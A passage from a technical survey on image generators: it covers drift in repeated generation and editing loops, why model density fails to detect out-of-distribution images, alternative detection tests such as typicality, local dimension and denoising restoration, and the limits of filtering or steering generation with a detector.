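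Other studies found that such loops settle quickly, sometimes on something still related to the start. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), consecutive pictures were similar from the second round onward. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop that began with "a happy day" and drifted from a wedding shoot to an ordinary garden walk. Both pictures fit the phrase, which specified almost nothing about the scene. Loops that began with a picture stayed closer to their starting point.

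### Ten edits in a row

Drift occurs even in repeated editing, where the model receives the whole previous picture and should therefore lose much less information at each step. *FreqEdit* (2025) found that FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image worked reliably for about five edits and deteriorated severely by ten. *ACEdit* (2026) notes that the published tests chained at most five edits, too few for the damage to build up.

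*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) uses a longer test, with 100 sessions of ten edits each. GPT-4o judged every picture. A session counted as collapsed once two consecutive pictures looked degraded, and as successful if all ten edits followed the instruction and left the rest of the picture consistent. The last two columns show the results after the researchers retrained the three open models.

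| Model | Collapsed | Succeeded | Collapsed, retrained | Succeeded, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 69% | 1% | – | – |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 61% | 15% | 3% | 52% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 55% | 3% | 2% | 44% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 25% | 12% | 4% | 38% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0% | 91% | – | – |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0% | 96% | – | – |

The researchers attribute the collapse to a mismatch between training and use. An editing model learns from clean pictures, but after the first edit it receives its own output, which contains small errors. The open models drifted even when told to leave everything unchanged. The autoencoder may add to these errors each time it encodes and decodes the picture. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) corrects drift in the autoencoder's latent space.

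The retraining uses the drift to create training examples. The model first copies a clean picture several times, feeding each copy back in, which produces a picture with the right content and the model's typical errors. It then learns to reproduce this damaged copy without adding further errors. It also learns to edit the damaged copy by matching, at selected denoising steps, the predictions of a frozen version of the model that receives the clean original.

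Training on damaged pictures is not enough by itself to prevent collapse. When the researchers instead trained Qwen's model on the frozen version's finished edits, 67% of sessions collapsed, compared with 55% without retraining. The successful method had one advantage in the test, because GPT-4o both selected the best versions of the model during training and judged the results. The method's benefit still lasted for ten edits, although training usually involved only about four successive copies.

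Nano Banana Pro can still degrade images over repeated edits, despite its zero collapse rate. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked it to copy pictures exactly, up to 100 times in a row, and noise became visible after about five to ten steps. They used large pictures with fine textures such as moss and feathers, where noise is easy to see. GPT-4o may also have overlooked milder damage in the study that reported the zero collapse rate. In *MTEdit* (2026), most of the models tested, including commercial ones, lost quality over eight edits, with visible flaws in the sky by the last.

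Automatic measures of quality often miss this damage. Of 23 measures that score a picture without an original for comparison, 21 rated noisy copies above clean ones. On BRISQUE, where lower is better, one picture's score improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies, even though noise had ruined the picture. Filtering a training set by such a score would keep the damaged pictures and could discard clean ones.

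### Leaving the distribution or sinking into it

Some of these loops drift out of the data distribution, producing illegible digits, cross-hatched faces and noisy copies. Others drift towards the most common images in the distribution, as with the repeated digits and the lighthouses, where each picture is acceptable but there is less variety. The direction depends on the errors that each pass adds. Random errors push samples out of the distribution, while guidance, truncation and short captions pull them towards its most common images.

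Repeated editing can both remove detail from a picture and add noise to it. In *Banana100*, an anime character's eyes soon went from four colours to two, while noise spread over the rest of the picture. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes how areas the user didn't ask to change drift towards the texture and style the generator usually produces, although the picture looks realistic after every edit. The result may still be a typical photograph, but it is no longer faithful to the user's original.

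A constraint that only keeps samples typical can stop outputs from drifting away from the training data, but it can't stop them from converging on generic images, such as a stormy lighthouse, because those images are already highly typical. In a retraining loop, the constraint can make this convergence worse. Suppose a filter discards the 10% of samples farthest from the mean of a Gaussian, and the next model fits a Gaussian to the rest. The variance falls to 62% of its previous value each round, so after five rounds it is about 9% of the original, even though the filter kept only typical samples.

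The card checker avoids this because it rejects pictures for breaking a rule and keeps rare ones that obey it. It still can't restore a valid combination that the model has stopped drawing, so the original images are still useful for variety. A similar safeguard for editing is to compare the result with the user's picture. Emu Edit does this by restoring pixels that an edit barely changed, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues, this method lowered the collapse rate of Qwen's model from 55% to 30%. It doesn't help when the user asks for new lighting or a new style, because nearly every pixel is supposed to change.

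## Detecting off-distribution images

To filter out bad generated images, a program can check playing cards and chessboards against known rules, but photographs in general follow no such rules, so researchers have looked for a general test of whether an image belongs to the data distribution. A natural candidate is the density that a generative model has learned. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting any input with a low density, and researchers were still recommending this in 2017. Experiments published in 2018 showed that it can fail completely on cases that look easy.

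### House numbers with a higher density than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into an image through reversible steps, so the density it assigns to any image can be calculated exactly. The researchers compared its densities for new CIFAR-10 photographs with its densities for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers not used in training.

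Bits per dimension measures density by the number of bits per pixel value that a compression program based on the model would need. Fewer bits mean a higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10, the dataset the model had learned, needed 3.464 bits on average, while images of house numbers needed only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

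The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing. A VAE and a model that generates images pixel by pixel behaved the same way. The effect appeared throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. But it did not occur in reverse. When Glow was trained on house numbers, it correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

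To find the cause, the researchers split Glow's log density into two terms. One is the log density of the noise vector that corresponds to the image, and the other measures how much the network stretches space around it. The stretching term accounted for the high density Glow assigned to images of house numbers. But the problem remained when they trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere. For that version, they attributed the gap mainly to the means and variances of the pixel values in the two datasets.

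### How a dense region can hold almost no probability

After training on CIFAR-10, Glow never generated anything like a house number, even though it assigned high density to house-number images. This is possible because the probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, so a high-density region can still have low probability if its volume is small enough. The same applies to the uniformly grey image in the discussion of the typical shell.

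*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses two clusters in three dimensions, a thin sheet and a thin thread, to illustrate how this could arise for images. Suppose the sheet is 1 unit long and 1 unit wide, the thread is 1 unit long, and both are a billionth of a unit thick. The thread then has a billionth of the sheet's volume. If it holds one millionth of the probability, its density is about 1,000 times that of the sheet, although only one sample in a million lands on it.

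A point can move in two directions along the sheet but in only one along the thread. The number of free directions is called the local intrinsic dimension. Photographs have far more free directions than three-dimensional clusters do, and each missing direction can raise the density. If each one raised it tenfold, a simple kind of image with 100 fewer free directions than a photograph could have the higher density even if the model generated it only once in 10⁹⁰ samples. The explanation also accounts for the one-way effect, because if the foreign images had more free directions than the training data, a high density would give them a high probability, and the model would generate them.

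Geometry alone doesn't explain why a model would put any density on house numbers. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues draw on earlier work, which found that flows concentrate on correlations between neighbouring pixels. House numbers have such correlations too. This emphasis on low-level features explains why the model assigns density to simple images, while typical sets explain why it doesn't generate them. The two explanations are therefore compatible, although *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes them as rivals.

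A better model may not solve the problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work by Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh showing that the problem can arise even with a perfectly estimated density, because density depends on how one records the data. Suppose a pixel's brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1. If a camera records x² instead, the density becomes 5 for a dark pixel (x = 0.1) and 0.56 for a bright one (x = 0.9). The pictures are the same, but a density threshold would now flag bright pixels before dark ones.

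### Testing for typical density

If a density can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low, a test should check for both. In a follow-up in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues compared the density of a batch of M images with the density that the model usually gives its training data. Their test calculates

|(1/M) · Σₘ (−log p(xₘ)) − H|

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many batches from photographs held back from training and chose a value that 99% of these batches stayed below. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged, using Glow.

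| Training data | Tested images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because density varies a lot from image to image, and averaging over M images shrinks this variation by a factor of √M. This is useful when a whole batch comes from the wrong source, such as a wrongly connected camera, but much less so when a generator produces one bad image in ten, since each batch would be mostly good.

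The test also misses foreign images whose densities match those of the training data. After training on celebrity faces, Glow gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same range of densities as faces. When the researchers calculated the test value over each whole set, the CIFAR-10 photographs even looked more typical than new faces. When the training data was CIFAR-10 and the foreign images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images.

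### Adding a test of local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues add a second condition to the density test, accepting an image only if both its density and its local dimension are high enough. An image of a house number passes the density test but should fail the dimension test.

To estimate the local dimension with a diffusion model, a program makes many copies of the image, adds a little noise to each, and records the score at each noisy copy. Near the data manifold, scores point back towards it, at right angles to the surface. The program counts the independent directions the scores cover and subtracts this count from the number of pixel values. The result is the number of directions along the surface, which is the estimated local dimension. In practice the scores cover every direction at least slightly, so the program ignores directions they cover less than a threshold amount. The researchers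 set this threshold by comparison with a simpler estimate from the training images.

They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random foreign image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. These are their results for diffusion models.

| Training data | Foreign images | Density alone | Density and dimension |
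|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

An AUC of 6.4% is far below chance, so reversing the density test would raise the score on that pair of datasets to 93.6%. But the reversed test would score only 0.4% on the last pair, and a user doesn't know in advance whether the foreign images will be simpler or more complex than the training data. Adding the second condition removes the need to know this. However, its scores are somewhat inflated, because the AUC for two thresholds uses the best combination of thresholds at every error rate, and finding that combination requires examples of the foreign images. Celebrity faces also remain hard to separate from CIFAR-10 photographs, perhaps because their local dimensions are similar.

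### Cartoons and blur at the highest densities

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) examined the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest density. They ran the usual sampler down to a chosen noise level, then continued without adding fresh noise. In theory, this reaches the densest clean image only if the data are Gaussian, but it worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a higher density than the image from the modified sampler.

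The densest images were poor. When the researchers removed the fresh noise early, while the images were still very noisy, the images came out nearly blank. Removing it at middle noise levels produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Removing it late produced blurred pictures.

They also blurred 192 photographs of faces by various amounts. Blurring always raised the density, and more blur raised it further. Across all 1,344 images, the log density had a 97% correlation with how small the compressed file was. The wide range of blur probably inflates this figure, and the correlation may be lower among sharp photographs alone. Still, the correlation fits the earlier results, since images of house numbers have plainer textures than images of animals and vehicles and so compress to smaller files.

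These findings qualify the view of Karras and colleagues that guidance helps by keeping samples out of low-density regions. A good sampler must also avoid regions of very high density, though ordinary random sampling already does. VAEs have a related fault, since they assigned higher likelihoods to samples decoded from holes in the prior than to real images.

One remedy corrects for an image's simplicity by comparing the density with the image's compressed file size. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests with flows, this raised the AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 6.3% to 83.5%, but lowered it from 98.7% to 77.1% when the roles were reversed.

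### Adding noise, restoring and comparing

In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) test images without using density. They add noise to an image and check how well a diffusion model restores it. The noise hides part of the image, and the model fills in that part using what it learned in training. If the image is similar to the training images, the restored version should resemble the original. A model trained on house numbers will tend to add the wrong details when it restores a face.

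The amount of noise matters. With very little, the model has almost nothing to fill in and restores foreign images well too. With a great deal, nothing of the original is left and even familiar images come back changed. Graham and colleagues therefore use 100 noise levels and proceed as follows for each image:

1. Add noise at each level and let the model remove it.
2. Compare each restored image with the original in two ways, by squared pixel error and by LPIPS, which compares the internal features of a network for recognising photographs.
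3. Convert each of the 200 differences into a standard score, using the usual differences for familiar images that played no part in training.
4. Average the standard scores. A high average marks the image as foreign.

The table compares the AUC of this method with those of three tests based on Glow. Density of states, the best earlier method, checks whether several statistics of the model, rather than just the density, are typical.

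| Training data | Foreign images | Density | Typicality | Density of states | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.1% | 88.6% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 52.3% | 40.3% | 54.6% | 68.5% |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 66.5% | 84.9% | 99.0% |
| Celebrity faces | The same, upside down | 57.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | The same, upside down | 50.2% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 58.2% |
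| SVHN | The same, mirrored | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.9% | 61.6% |

Restoration did best in every row. Its AUC was at least 99.3% on medical scans, where the off-distribution images showed a different organ or came from a different kind of scanner.

Much of this success came from the measure used to compare images. Restoration scored only 40.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with squared pixel error alone, but 98.5% with LPIPS alone. LPIPS relies on a network trained on a large collection of other photographs, so the test uses information that the diffusion model doesn't have. Pixel error did better than LPIPS on CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces, so the researchers combine the two.

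The method needs 5,050 runs of the network per image, about five times as many as it takes to generate an image in 1,000 steps. Using 25 noise levels cuts this to 1,225 runs and lowers the AUC by only 0.6 points on average. Graham and colleagues consider such delays acceptable for medical scans but not for self-driving cars.

Restoration can also fail in principle, because a model won't necessarily restore unfamiliar images badly. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, point out that it sometimes restores them as well as or better than familiar ones. They add a second signal, the sensitivity of the network's internal features during denoising, which remained informative in such cases. Combining the two signals raised the average AUC by about 6 points over the strongest earlier methods and took much less computing time. Another method, DiffPath, measures how fast an image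 changes, and how sharply its path bends, as a diffusion model turns it into noise, instead of comparing images.

### Density in a classifier's features

Another space may be better than pixels for measuring density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the internal features of ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs. Unlike Stable Diffusion's autoencoder latents, these features have no decoder to turn them back into pixels.

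Järve and colleagues also prove that a density test is the best possible when foreign images are spread evenly over the space. The ideal test ranks images by the ratio of their density among foreign images to their density among familiar ones. An even spread makes the numerator constant, so only the density among familiar images affects the ranking. In pixel space, evenly spread images would look like random static, so the theorem supports using pixel density to detect static but not house numbers. The researchers suggest that some transformation of the space could always spread foreign images evenly, but they leave the proof to future work. Finding that transformation would presumably require knowing what the foreign images look like.

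The table gives the AUC of three scores, both for foreign images that are similar to the training data and for those that are not. The first score is the density of the features. The second converts the features into the matching noise vector and takes that vector's density under a Gaussian. The third adds heavy noise and checks whether the model predicts the noise much better when given one likely class than when given the others.

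| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | ImageNet-200, similar | ImageNet-200, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of features | 87.3% | 91.7% | 52.2% | 63.8% |
| Density of matching noise | 89.4% | 92.5% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| Noise prediction by class | 87.7% | 90.4% | 80.9% | 85.7% |
| Density under a simple Gaussian | 69.2% | 75.4% | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% |

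On CIFAR-10, density detects off-distribution images far better in this space than on pixels. On ImageNet-200, it is close to chance for images similar to the training data, and a simple Gaussian does better than the diffusion model. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. Distance to the nearest training images, measured in the same features, did at least as well as density in every column of the results table and needed no diffusion model. The features therefore seem to contribute more to detection than the density does.

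A detector with a high AUC can still have a substantial error rate. The distance method had an AUC of 90.6% on images similar to those in CIFAR-10, but when set to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 34% of the other.

### Foreign inputs and a generator's own errors

All these experiments test whether a method can detect images that came from another source. A developer who wants to filter a generator's output needs to know whether each generated image is any good. Papers on detection often use the same words for both tasks, but success at the first is little evidence of success at the second.

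None of the five studies described so far tests the second task. Both studies by Nalisnick and colleagues, and those by Graham, Kamkari and Järve and their colleagues, used images from other datasets or flipped versions of familiar ones. Kamkari and colleagues also included generated images, but they treated all of them as good images that the test should accept, and checked only whether it could separate them from foreign images.

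House numbers differ from photographs of animals in colour, texture and subject, whereas a hand with six fingers has normal skin, lighting and background, and only the arrangement is wrong. The closest equivalent in the benchmarks is the flipped house number, which has ordinary strokes and colours in the wrong arrangement. On these images the best method reached only 58.2% and 61.6%. Upside-down faces were much easier, at 93.3%, so detectors don't miss every error of arrangement. The 50.5% score on mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs is not a failure, because a horse may face either way.

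In principle, too, a generator's density can't reliably identify the generator's errors. A typicality test checks whether an image could have come from the model, and every generated image did. If a developer set the threshold to accept 99% of the model's own samples, the test would reject about 1% of the output, whatever share was bad. Restoration has a similar weakness, since a model that drew a sixth finger may well restore it. A useful test needs information beyond the final image and the model's density, such as a rule, a separate network or a record of how the image formed, which the trajectory-variance test for extra fingers uses.

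Agreement between several samples is not enough either. Programs that reconstruct medical scans sometimes produce many versions and treat regions where they differ as doubtful. If every version contains the same false lesion, that region will not be treated as doubtful. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that without a guaranteed way to remove off-distribution versions, this measure of doubt may be wrong, and an invented structure may appear as a confident finding.

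Tests of the second task exist, mostly in other lines of research. Aithal and colleagues labelled 128 generated hands, and Fu and colleagues built automatic counters because they saw that the field lacked practical ways to measure such errors systematically. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes a dataset of generated images that people scored for invented content. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts partway through sampling whether the objects named in the prompt will appear, so that a program can stop early if the image is going to fail. This detects a mismatch with the prompt, but an image can pass even if every object in it is malformed.

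### What a filter leaves behind

A filter's value depends on how common bad images are before it runs. The variance test for hands removed 80% of the bad images and kept 81% of the good ones. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images and 10% are bad. The filter leaves 20 of the 100 bad images and 729 of the 900 good ones, so 2.7% of the remaining images are bad. It also discards 251 images, 171 of them good.

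The next table repeats the calculation for other starting rates, assuming that the filter is equally accurate throughout.

| Bad images before | Bad images after | Output discarded | Good images among those discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 25% | 68% |
| 30% | 9.6% | 37% | 36% |
| 50% | 19.8% | 50% | 19% |

The filter always divides the ratio of bad to good images by about four, so it leaves many errors from a poor generator but very few from a good one. If its accuracy stays fixed as generators improve, a growing share of the images it rejects are good, until nearly all of them are. Someone who can generate another picture in seconds may not mind losing a fifth of the good ones, but a company that pays for each image might.

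Some kinds of good images may be discarded more often than others. A detector that flags unusual images will reject more of those with rare poses, uncommon objects or new combinations, but would probably accept an exact copy of a training image. Counting only the remaining errors would miss both effects, so Bhosale and colleagues count memorised images separately.

### Steering by a detector

Instead of discarding bad images, a sampler could use the detector to avoid making them. At each step, a program would calculate the detector's suspicion D for the denoised estimate, trace it back to the noisy image x and move x so as to reduce it:

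x ← x − η · ∇D(x̂₀)

where η is the step size. This wastes no images, but, like the gradient search over starting noise, it can exploit weaknesses in the score. A filter that keeps 75% of images can make a fault that it never notices at most a third more common, whereas steering has no such limit.

Karczewski and colleagues changed an image generator's sampler to produce higher-density images. Every change raised the density score, but the images turned into cartoons or lost their detail. Density is known to be a bad detector of off-distribution images, so the result doesn't show that a better detector would fail in the same way.

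*Are we really tilting?* (2026) gives examples from FLUX.1-dev, a much larger model. It steers sampling with rewards instead of a detector, but the mechanism is the same. Simple steering that rewarded brightness in one region of a picture of a welder removed the welder, and rewarding blueness removed the orange from a fox's fur. Steering with ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, raised the score but produced images that didn't follow part of the prompt. A damped form of steering kept the welder and the fox's colour and still reached high rewards, so the steering method matters as well as the score.

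The clearest experiment with an actual detector steers in the opposite direction. In *GOOD*, a method from 2025, Gao, Liu and colleagues deliberately generate strange images so that a classifier can learn to recognise them. One of their two detectors is the classifier's energy,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

where fₖ(x) is the classifier's score for class k. The energy is high when no class fits well. The other detector is the distance from the image's features to those of nearby training images. The sampler starts from a prompt that names a familiar class, such as "tiger", and moves towards higher energy or greater distance.

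Larger steps gave images that looked stranger in style and content, and their energy differed more from that of real photographs. This correlation is some evidence that a detector's gradient can carry real information. After training on these images, the classifier was set to accept 95% of familiar images and wrongly accepted 9.2% of photographs from a collection of plants and animals, compared with 18.3% for the best earlier method that trained on synthetic images. This benchmark, too, consists of unfamiliar photographs and doesn't test a generator's own errors.

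A detector that can steer images away from the training data may not be able to steer them back. Almost any large change to a photograph takes it away from the data, so even a crude detector can be used to produce strange images. To repair a bad image, the detector must correctly identify which of many possible changes would fix it. Minimising the energy would favour images that are easy for the classifier to label, but these can still contain errors such as the wrong number of fingers.

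Some methods use the detector's signal without making it an optimization target. *RODS* (2025) describes one that marks the unfamiliar regions of an input image, runs separate diffusion processes for the familiar and unfamiliar parts, and then merges the results. The detector's output determines where each process applies. Because the sampler isn't optimized to lower the detector's score, it isn't steered toward the detector's mistakes, though a mistake in the mask can still harm the image.

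When a sampler uses a detector to guide generation, a low suspicion score is no longer good evidence that the image is sound, because the sampler has adjusted the image to lower the score. The developer needs another test, preferably one with different weaknesses, such as human inspection or a program that counts fingers.
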